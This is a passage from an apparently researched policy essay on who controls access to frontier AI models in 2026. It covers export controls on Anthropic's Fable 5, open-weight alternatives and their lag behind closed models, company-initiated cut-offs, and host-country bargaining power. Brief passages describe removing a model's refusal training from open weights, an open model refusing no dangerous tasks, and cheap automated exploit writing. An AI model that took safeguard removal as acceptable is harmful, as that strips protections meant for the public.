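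Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 partners, including those abroad, had to wait longer while the company worked with the government to extend access to them.

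In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and these then went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. So the government had affected how the model behaved as well as who could use it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model had become worse, though their complaints do not establish a cause.

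### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter. The US Export Administration Regulations determine which goods, software and technical information need a licence to be sent abroad. With an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

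The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had never before used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds given in the Commerce Department's letter. The first lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will obtain an item. This does not easily explain a ban that also covered Canadians. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on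 Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process for using this second power.

An export control also needs an export. When someone in Toronto types a question to a model in Virginia and reads the answer, it isn't obvious what has crossed the border. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

| What might count as the export | What happens in ordinary use | Difficulty for the June order |
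|---|---|---|
| The weights | They stay on the servers that Anthropic uses | A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers |
| The answers | They reach the user | Only a few answers could count as controlled technical information, and the order covered the whole model |
| Access to the running model | The user sends requests and receives answers | The Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as outside export controls |

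The order relied on access, the broadest of these readings. For foreigners inside the United States, it also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covers only the release of the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who never sees the weights or the source code has not received it.

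The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copied its models' abilities in this way. If using a model lets people copy it, giving them access is a little like giving them the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software, which the deemed-export rule does not cover in the form that computers execute, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from that form to the source code.

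That comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers, because a clerk who uses a model to summarise a claim learns almost nothing about how to build one. It is less persuasive for a laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen questions, so a rule aimed at such laboratories would have had a stronger basis than a ban on all foreigners.

Other evidence counts against the government's reading. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it. The bill is weaker evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. In the government's favor, Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out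 that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. A model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing these controls exist to govern.

No court decided the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued the government on June 23. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, never sued over the order. Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have put the share sale at risk.

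The order therefore worked for almost three weeks despite its doubtful legal basis. A plausible claim to the legal authority that Farrell and Newman describe was enough when backed by the threat of penalties and a 90-minute deadline.

Fable 5 ran only on machines that Anthropic used or that its cloud partners operated, and by midnight nobody in the world could use it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controls on files, which people can copy, but not to controls on a model that runs only on such machines. Reddie says foreign customers receive access to a capability rather than possession of a technology, and warns that this makes companies the gatekeepers.

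It is also hard to predict which model such an order might restrict next. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests that officials could apply. They could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is, on the grounds that nobody can take it back once it has spread. The second test could cover almost any frontier model, and the Commerce Department has not published a standard that specifies which test applies.

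### What could a foreign owner of chips still run?

The order did not affect open-weight models. A company in Frankfurt with enough accelerators could keep running any it had already downloaded and could download new ones. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7 Code on the day of the order, according to Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*. The model has a trillion weights, as Kimi K2 does, so the sixteen A100 chips in the earlier cost example should be able to hold it. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) counted four open models that companies could switch to within the week, from Moonshot, Canada's Cohere and China's Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

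These models could do some of the same work. When Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, also produced that demonstration, so the task was probably not very demanding. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that other models could do what Fable 5 did. The result does not show that Kimi K2.7 could replace Fable 5 on harder work, let alone replace Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

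Even a company without chips could use Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or pay a host for an open-weight model. Kilo, which sells access to many models, lists three hosts for MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model that had become popular with Kilo's customers since the shutdown. Most users of Fable 5 probably lost fairly little, whether or not they owned hardware, like the customer with a good alternative in the earlier $100 job example.

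Owning chips would have mattered much more if the order had covered every closed American model and every American host. The Frankfurt company could then have kept working, while a competitor that rented from an American host would have had to find another host. European lawmakers were thinking of something like this when they called the American power a "kill switch", as Sobhan reports. Washington has also considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which could affect what the Frankfurt company can download next.

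Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that the shutdown raised doubts about relying on American AI and created an opening for Zhipu's new model. By mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But it is hard to tell how many customers left because of the shutdown, since companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models. The share of open-weight models on Vercel's gateway had also been growing since April.

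### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

The US government restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a request rather than an order. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before its release. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

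OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman described a larger government role in a memo to employees, quoted by Quartz (2026), where he wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer.

The general release came on July 9, after the administration approved it. In an interview reported by Quartz (2026), Altman said that the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director took part in the process. OpenAI had publicly argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

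The delay lasted about two weeks, and existing customers could still use GPT-5.5. It showed that the government can decide who gets a model first without a law that requires its approval. Officials had reason to expect cooperation, because two weeks earlier they had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which they said had refused a request. But fear of similar controls may not have been decisive, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown.

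### What companies did by their own choice

Companies do not need a government order to cut off customers. Their terms of service already give them wide discretion, and in 2025 and 2026 they used it in several ways:

| Decision | Notice | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts most of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude (June 2025) | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | Limited computing capacity; a reported sale to OpenAI |
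| Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's general access to Claude (August 2025) | None reported | Breach of its ban on using Claude to build competing products |
| Anthropic puts weekly limits on Claude subscriptions (August 2025) | One month | Nonstop use by some subscribers; sharing and resale of accounts |
| Anthropic bars companies with majority Chinese ownership (September 2025) | None; effective at once | Legal and security risks |
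| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT (February 2026) | About two weeks | Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day |

Windsurf, a maker of programming software, depended on Claude for one of its main features. In June 2025, while news outlets were reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut the company's direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep what it had for lasting partners. Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough, and it stopped offering the models directly to its free users. The sale to OpenAI fell through. Cognition bought Windsurf in July instead and announced that the product had full access to Claude again.

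Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Wired reported that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, and the company called OpenAI's use a direct violation. It let OpenAI keep enough access to compare the models and test their safety. The cutoff probably did OpenAI little harm, since it had its own models. The same rule matters more to a small company, because a developer can turn a customer into a competitor by entering the customer's market.

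Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could get around this through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned by companies based in an unsupported country, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the authorities, and that the companies could use its models to advance their own AI work. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Under this rule, a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore would be barred from using Claude, however much hardware it owned there.

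The weekly limits affected fewer people. Anthropic estimated, based on usage at the time, that they would apply to less than 5% of subscribers. Most of those affected could buy more use at the standard API price, so the limits worked largely as a price rise for the heaviest users. Anthropic changed subscribers' access again when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. They could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and then had to pay for it with separate usage credits. Anthropic also required all Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to study attempts to get around its safeguards, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with customers.

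OpenAI had first tried to remove GPT-4o in August 2025, when it replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5 without warning. So many users protested that it restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. It retired the model for good in February 2026, despite further protests. ChatGPT has so many users that OpenAI's figure of 0.1% probably meant hundreds of thousands of people. They could all switch to a newer model, but some wanted GPT-4o in particular, and they could not have kept it however much hardware they had, because OpenAI had never released its weights.

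Some of these decisions had to do with a shortage of chips. Anthropic cited limited capacity in the Windsurf case, and subscribers who run Claude all day use machines that others could use. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of GPT-5.6 on Cerebras chips in July 2026, but only to selected customers until it had more capacity. More hardware would have made restrictions like these less necessary, but it would not have helped the Chinese-owned firm in Singapore.

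### How common are cut-offs?

A list of cut-offs is a biased sample, because news outlets rarely report that a service kept working. It can show that companies and governments are able to withdraw a model, and how fast, but not how often a typical customer loses access. Estimating that would require knowing how many customers kept their access each year on terms they could accept. Companies also change terms in their customers' favour. For example, on the day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to 20 partners, it announced that Terra, the middle model of the series, would perform about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price.

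The table can also understate how often companies and governments use control over access. A small reseller that loses its account seldom makes the news, and a customer that avoids a forbidden use never triggers a cut-off. Outsiders don't hear about every private government request. The public learned about Lutnick's June 12 letter because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. Most of the reasons in the table come from the companies themselves and may leave out commercial motives.

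When companies chose to restrict access themselves, they mostly affected particular groups, such as rivals, heavy users and Chinese-owned firms. These groups could usually buy from someone else, though switching often had drawbacks. The June order, by contrast, cut off everyone's access to a model within hours, and the US government could have given the same order to any of Anthropic's main American competitors. A second contract with another American developer therefore gives a foreign buyer good protection in a commercial dispute but little in a dispute with Washington.

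### Models withheld from the public

Developers can also withhold a model from the general public. HSF Kramer reports that in April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for public release and let only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies test it. Everyone else had to wait until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

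By July 9 Fable 5 was back and GPT-5.6 was on general release, but Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, according to Quartz. A foreign bank with its own data centre could not have run Mythos 5 there, because it had no way to obtain the weights.

A developer could also keep a model to itself and use it, for example, to write software or do research. The model would not appear in market share figures, and no customer could complain of losing access, but it could give the developer an advantage that outsiders could not buy or measure. The owner of a large data centre could rent it to the developer, and perhaps even run the model on the developer's behalf, without being allowed to use the model.

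## Do downloadable models make hardware ownership count?

The objection to spreading hardware assumes that the models worth running are closed. Supporters of open weights reply that hardware owners do not need the best model if they have a good one that they can run without permission and that nobody can withdraw. Customers of Fable 5 had no such protection in June 2026. The strength of this reply depends first on how good the downloadable models are.

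### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to alarm people in Silicon Valley and Washington. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable and a version of GPT-5.6, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged that K3 had cut the American lead from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

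Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models by counting the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this for the main releases since 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on September 1. K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model when it came out on December 1, was 175 days behind.

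The gap grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. K3 must have been more than six months behind when K3.1 Pro replaced it, so an owner who always ran Moonshot's newest model would have been two to six months behind during the second half of 2026.

The result also depends on the tests. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index in July, while the stronger K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Raschka avoided this problem by using a separate index that puts old and new models on one scale. Estimates for the same model can still differ by months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3 almost ten months behind at its release in December 2024, level with Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* gives it 94.1 points on a different mix of tests, against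 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was only seven months older.

Public tests may understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If open-weight developers do this more, or if their models are weaker on unfamiliar problems, a hardware owner with unusual work will notice a larger gap than public tests show. Testers can also underrate an open-weight model if they use a host that runs it carelessly.

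Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding or exploiting a flaw. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the second, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and says its setup probably underrates open-weight models slightly.

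In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, with the newer GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this result and a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In general ability, the gap averaged four months over the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

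| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3, 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3, 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |
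| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

How far an owner lags behind the frontier also depends on its hardware. Only an owner with enough accelerators to run a model the size of K3.1 Pro can be just three months behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier after a year or less. Better hardware can therefore bring an owner several months closer to the frontier.

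### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes available, but its developer has it earlier. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in June, the published gap is three months, although the company had a five-month lead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

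Such delays have happened. Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the public could use Fable 5. In August, OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own rules (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). A comparison of public models that month would have left out Astra.

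Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, but hardware owners cannot run them. The published gap is the relevant one for a company choosing between models it can get. The larger, hidden gap matters for what the developers themselves can do, for example in research or in attacking and defending software.

The same gap in months can also be worth more to one buyer than to another. In the invented example of the $100 job, suppose an open-weight model three months behind does work worth $98. It costs $10 to run, so the closed provider can charge at most $12. If the job is instead to find flaws that the older model misses, its work might be worth only $40, and the closed provider could charge up to $70. The insurance clerk is probably in the first position and the bank's security team in the second. Interconnects describes a similar market, in which open-weight models make a task far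 cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### The July 2026 letter and its signers

K3's success led some American officials to consider limits on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on July 24 with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

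The signers argue that open weights let a startup, university or public agency build on an advanced model without training one or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". Customers can keep their data, adapt the model and run it wherever they like, so no provider can lock them in. Competition then spreads from models to chips, clouds and applications. The signers concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they answer that defenders need models comparable to attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The June shutdown was then a recent example of such a failure.

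Most of the signers would earn money from the world they describe. Nvidia and Dell sell the machines on which people run downloaded models. Without open weights, a few closed developers would be the main buyers of AI chips, and large buyers can bargain hard or design their own chips. Microsoft rents out machines and hosts open-weight models. Mistral and Meta have released such models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Perplexity and Replit build applications and would like the models they build on to be cheap, as would the venture capital firms that fund such companies.

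OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by its business interests. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed the company on the opposite side and noted that closed-model laboratories stand to gain when governments scrutinise open ones. By July 27, OpenAI and Google had both signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Signing a letter commits a company to little, and both companies could also expect to benefit if Washington stayed out of decisions about model releases.

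The signers may be right about customers' control despite their interests, but the letter offers little to an organisation with nowhere to run a model. The signers in effect admit that weights are not enough when they ask policymakers to widen access to compute for startups and researchers.

### Amodei's argument about compute

Anthropic did not sign. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with the signers that such models widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

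The investor Gavin Baker had said on the All-In podcast that Anthropic wanted a world in which only it and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. Amodei replied in a post on X on August 15, 2026, that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulations are, because of the scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers use more compute and data to train them. He argued that whoever has the most compute can train the best models. If a developer gives away the weights, other people still need compute to run them, so openness would "shift the concentration somewhat" towards those with the most chips. He thought these were roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware providers. He concluded that rules and fair institutions must be the main limits on the companies' power.

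The first half of this argument has broad support. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay that presents the decline of decentralised computing as a loss, also notes that computers became smaller and more distributed after the 1970s, while AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres.

Running a model takes much less compute than training it. Sixty-four accelerators, enough for a production service with a model like K3, cost around $1.6 million. Thousands of companies, universities and governments could afford that, even if few have enough work to make it economical. So many more organizations can run a strong model than just the frontier laboratories and hardware providers, but few of the others could run it for a hundred million people.

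Anthropic earns its money by selling closed models, and Kahn reports that its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. It would lose customers if they believed that downloading a model solved their problem. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Amodei answers that the laws his company has supported exempt smaller developers, and that he favours stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

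He also supports two measures that are not bans but would probably widen the gap. One would keep American chips and chip-making equipment from China. The other would stop industrial-scale distillation, which Anthropic argues brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If Anthropic is right, stopping distillation would leave hardware owners everywhere with weaker models to download, because the best open-weight models come from China. That would be a side effect of his stated aim, which is to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority.

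### When each bottleneck binds

The letter's signers worry about permission to use models, while Amodei worries about access to the machines that run them. A user needs both, so who is right depends on what that user lacks. A university with idle accelerators and no good model gains most from a release of weights. A hospital that can download K3.1 Pro but has nowhere to run it gains most from hardware or a competitive hosting market.

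How much hardware ownership matters also depends on the size of the job. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. At that price, a small group with downloaded weights can do something that recently required rare skill, without permission or a large data centre. But a defender would have to spend $10 million to run equally expensive checks on 10,000 programs. Many of the most valuable uses of AI, such as research and software development, benefit from more attempts, so an organisation that can afford a thousand times as many has an advantage over another with the same weights.

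The signers' case is therefore strongest when an open-weight model is good enough for a modest-sized job and the user has machines or can choose among hosts. Amodei's case is strongest when success depends on how much computation someone can pay for, or when people want to influence the next model, which somebody has to train.

Amodei uses his argument to support regulation, but as the $100 example suggested, it is also a reason to spread chips among many independent owners once good model weights are free to download.

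### What critics of openness add

Some researchers doubt that open models spread power, even when people can run them. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West examine what goes into an AI system: models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They accept that openness has benefits, since it lets outsiders inspect a model to some extent, reuse it and build on it. But releasing a model does not change who controls the other ingredients, and they conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI.

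They also describe how large companies gained from earlier open-source software. A company that gives away a widely used programming framework gets free improvements from outsiders, and developers learn to build for its products. Meta created PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models, and Nvidia's own software has long made its chips the easiest to use. In 2024 Widder and colleagues warned that powerful companies were trying to shape policy by claiming either that openness serves innovation and democracy or that it threatens safety. People made both claims again in July 2026, and each side again included companies that would profit if it won.

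Their conclusion is about power over the whole industry, and it does not rule out smaller gains. A ministry that runs K3.1 Pro on its own machines has no influence over Moonshot or Nvidia, but Washington could not have switched off its model in June.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models are harder to use than free software. Anyone with a laptop can use most free software, but a large model is usable only if somebody supplies compute, adapts it, turns it into a service and supervises it. Few organisations can do all of that, so the paper calls for public institutions to provide these things. Amodei sees the same obstacle but favours a different remedy, putting more weight on rules for the companies.

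Even people who run models at home depend on other people's choices. Many use llama.cpp, a free program that runs open-weight models on ordinary computers. An August 2026 study of the project found that users gain the ability to run models, while maintainers and hardware firms keep influence over the defaults. Defaults matter because most people never change them. Someone has to decide which new models the program supports first, how it compresses weights, and which chips get carefully tuned code. A hardware firm that pays engineers to write such code can make the program run faster on its own chips, even though the program is free to everyone.

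This influence is weaker than a closed developer's. The source code is public, so a dissatisfied user can change a setting, keep an old version or start a rival project. An ordinary user may not have the skill to do this, but once one skilled person has done the work, others can copy it.

### Networks without a central operator

Some projects try to avoid large data centres by joining many people's chips into one service. There are two main ways to do this. The network can split one model, so that each computer holds a few of its layers and passes partial results to the next. Or each participant can hold a complete copy, and the network sends each request to one of them.

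Splitting a model lets small machines take part, but it is slow. For each token, data must pass through every group of layers in order. If a model is spread over ten homes and each step takes 50 milliseconds, mostly because of the internet connection, the user gets two tokens per second. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, which ran a model with 176 billion weights on consumer graphics cards at about one token per second. The data-centre setups in Erdil's analysis gave each user more than 100 tokens per second. Running complete copies avoids this delay, but every participant then needs a machine big enough for the whole model, which for K3 excludes nearly everyone.

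Either kind of network can run only models whose weights its participants hold. Anthropic could not let strangers run Claude on their own computers without giving them the weights, or at least pieces of the weights that they might put together. A decentralised network therefore adds hosts for open-weight models but does not make the weights of closed models available. Its customers must also trust unknown participants to run the promised model and keep the text they see private, although technical checks can reduce both risks.

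David and Daniil Liberman, who founded a decentralised computing network called Gonka, argue in a Fortune commentary (2026) that control of compute has become more like a geopolitical chokepoint than a market position, and that no antitrust law protects a country that loses the race for infrastructure. Both claims are plausible, though the Libermans have an obvious interest in making them. A founder can easily publish the number of chips connected to a network, but that number only measures supply. Rewards paid in the network's own currency can attract chip owners before there are any customers. Evidence of demand would have to come from outside the network, for example from a gateway that records how many tokens paying customers send to it and how many they send to ordinary hosts.

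Decentralised ownership does not guarantee decentralised control either. If participants vote in proportion to the computing power they contribute, a company with a large data centre can outvote thousands of hobbyists. Influence would then shift towards chip owners, as Amodei describes, even though the network was designed to prevent concentration.

### The next version

A downloaded model stays as good as it was, while closed models improve. To keep up, hardware owners need developers to keep training and releasing new downloadable models, and those developers are companies that need income.

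According to Willison (2026), Moonshot's K3 licence already requires a separate agreement from any company that sells the use of models as a service if the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. This clause does not stop a bank from running K3 for its own staff. But the large hosts need Moonshot's permission, and only they can serve most of the people who lack hardware. Seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter at the end of July, and most charged the same $3 per million input tokens as Moonshot. For older open-weight models, the most expensive host sometimes charged several times as much as the cheapest. If hosts must share their revenue with the developer, they have less room to undercut its prices.

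Alibaba was preparing a similar arrangement for its Qwen3.8 Max model, according to a Reuters report relayed by the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026). Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* recounts that Alibaba has also tried keeping its most advanced Qwen model exclusive to its own cloud. A developer that releases weights while it is catching up may stop once it leads. People could keep using the copies they already had, but at the current pace of progress those copies would be well behind the newest models within a year.

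### The model's built-in behaviour

The developer also decides what the model learns. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot cut hacking material from the model's training before releasing the weights. Many people will welcome that, but a security team that wants to use the model to attack its own network and find weak points first gets a tool that Moonshot deliberately weakened.

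Owners can change some traits much more easily than others. AISI notes that someone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some models hardly refuse even without such changes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks with dangerous uses, and the model refused none of them. Restoring a missing skill is harder, because the owner must find suitable data and pay for more training.

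Other traits are built in more deeply. The Libermans point out that developers train large models mostly on English text, and that the same request takes more tokens in other languages. The difference is easiest to see on a bill, but owning the machine does not remove it. If a sentence takes twice as many tokens in the user's language as in English, the user's own chips must do about twice as much work to write it.

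### The law

A government can punish companies for using a downloadable model even if it cannot delete every copy. In July 2026 some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reports that the administration had also weighed sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American models through distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that officials who disliked open weights had stopped short of explicitly asking for a full ban.

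A ban on use would force an American bank running K3 on its own accelerators to stop, even though the machines and the file still worked. Sanctions on Moonshot could instead reach the large hosts first. Interconnected explains that hosts used to download a model without having any legal relationship with its developer, whereas the new licence ties them to Moonshot. An American host could hardly sign or keep such an agreement with a company under sanctions. Moonshot's attempt to earn money from open weights has therefore given Washington a way to restrict hosting that it did not have with earlier releases.

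Anthropic argues that criminals and foreign armies would ignore a ban, and that it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. The effect on hardware owners outside the United States would depend largely on whether the US government also threatened foreign firms, as it did with its 2018 sanctions on Iran. A German manufacturer with large American sales might then stop using a Chinese model to protect those sales, even though no German law required it to.

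American models would soften the effect of a ban. By Raschka's measure, an owner forced to switch from K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo on December 3, 2026, would have gone from 93 to 177 days behind the closed frontier. Ergo scored about as high as Fable 5.

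## Can the owners of hardware bargain for better access?

Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo still has no say over the more capable closed models. But the developers of those models need electricity, building sites and chips, many of which other people control. An owner could offer capacity in exchange for access, and how much access it can get depends on how badly the developer needs that particular owner.

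### What a site is worth to a developer

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, such a site would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would cost about $550 million of that, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices doubled. So the most valuable thing a host can offer is a quick connection to power. They estimate that a large project typically takes 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, compared with 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

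These figures also give a rough idea of a host's bargaining power. In the basic version of the model, the data centre is worth 3.5%, or about $350 million, more in the UAE than in the United States. A developer that could build in either place would give up at most that much to build in the UAE. For a one-gigawatt site, which is ten times the size, the limit would be about $3.5 billion. As with the $100 job, the price depends on the buyer's next-best alternative, but here the buyer is the AI company.

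The UAE's advantage is fragile. The basic version of the calculation leaves out the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. If the war delays construction by six months and raises building and insurance costs, the UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States, and in a long war it falls 7.8% behind. A one-year delay in the United States would put the UAE, Finland, Canada and India all ahead of it. Differences of a few percent are uncertain in a model built on public data. The calculation also compares sites one at a time, but a developer that wants every site it can get has no spare site to use instead.

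A host country gains bargaining power once a foreign company has filled a data centre there with expensive chips, because the company cannot easily leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a large host, or a group of hosts, to the oil producers in OPEC. Even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could give them influence if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. However, a host that carried out the threat would lose tax revenue and perhaps its own AI services. The chips also need replacing every three to six years, and replacements from Nvidia may need an American export licence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that a host does not automatically control the models in its territory, and that a local copy falls behind without the developer's updates.

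### Leicht's case for mutual dependence

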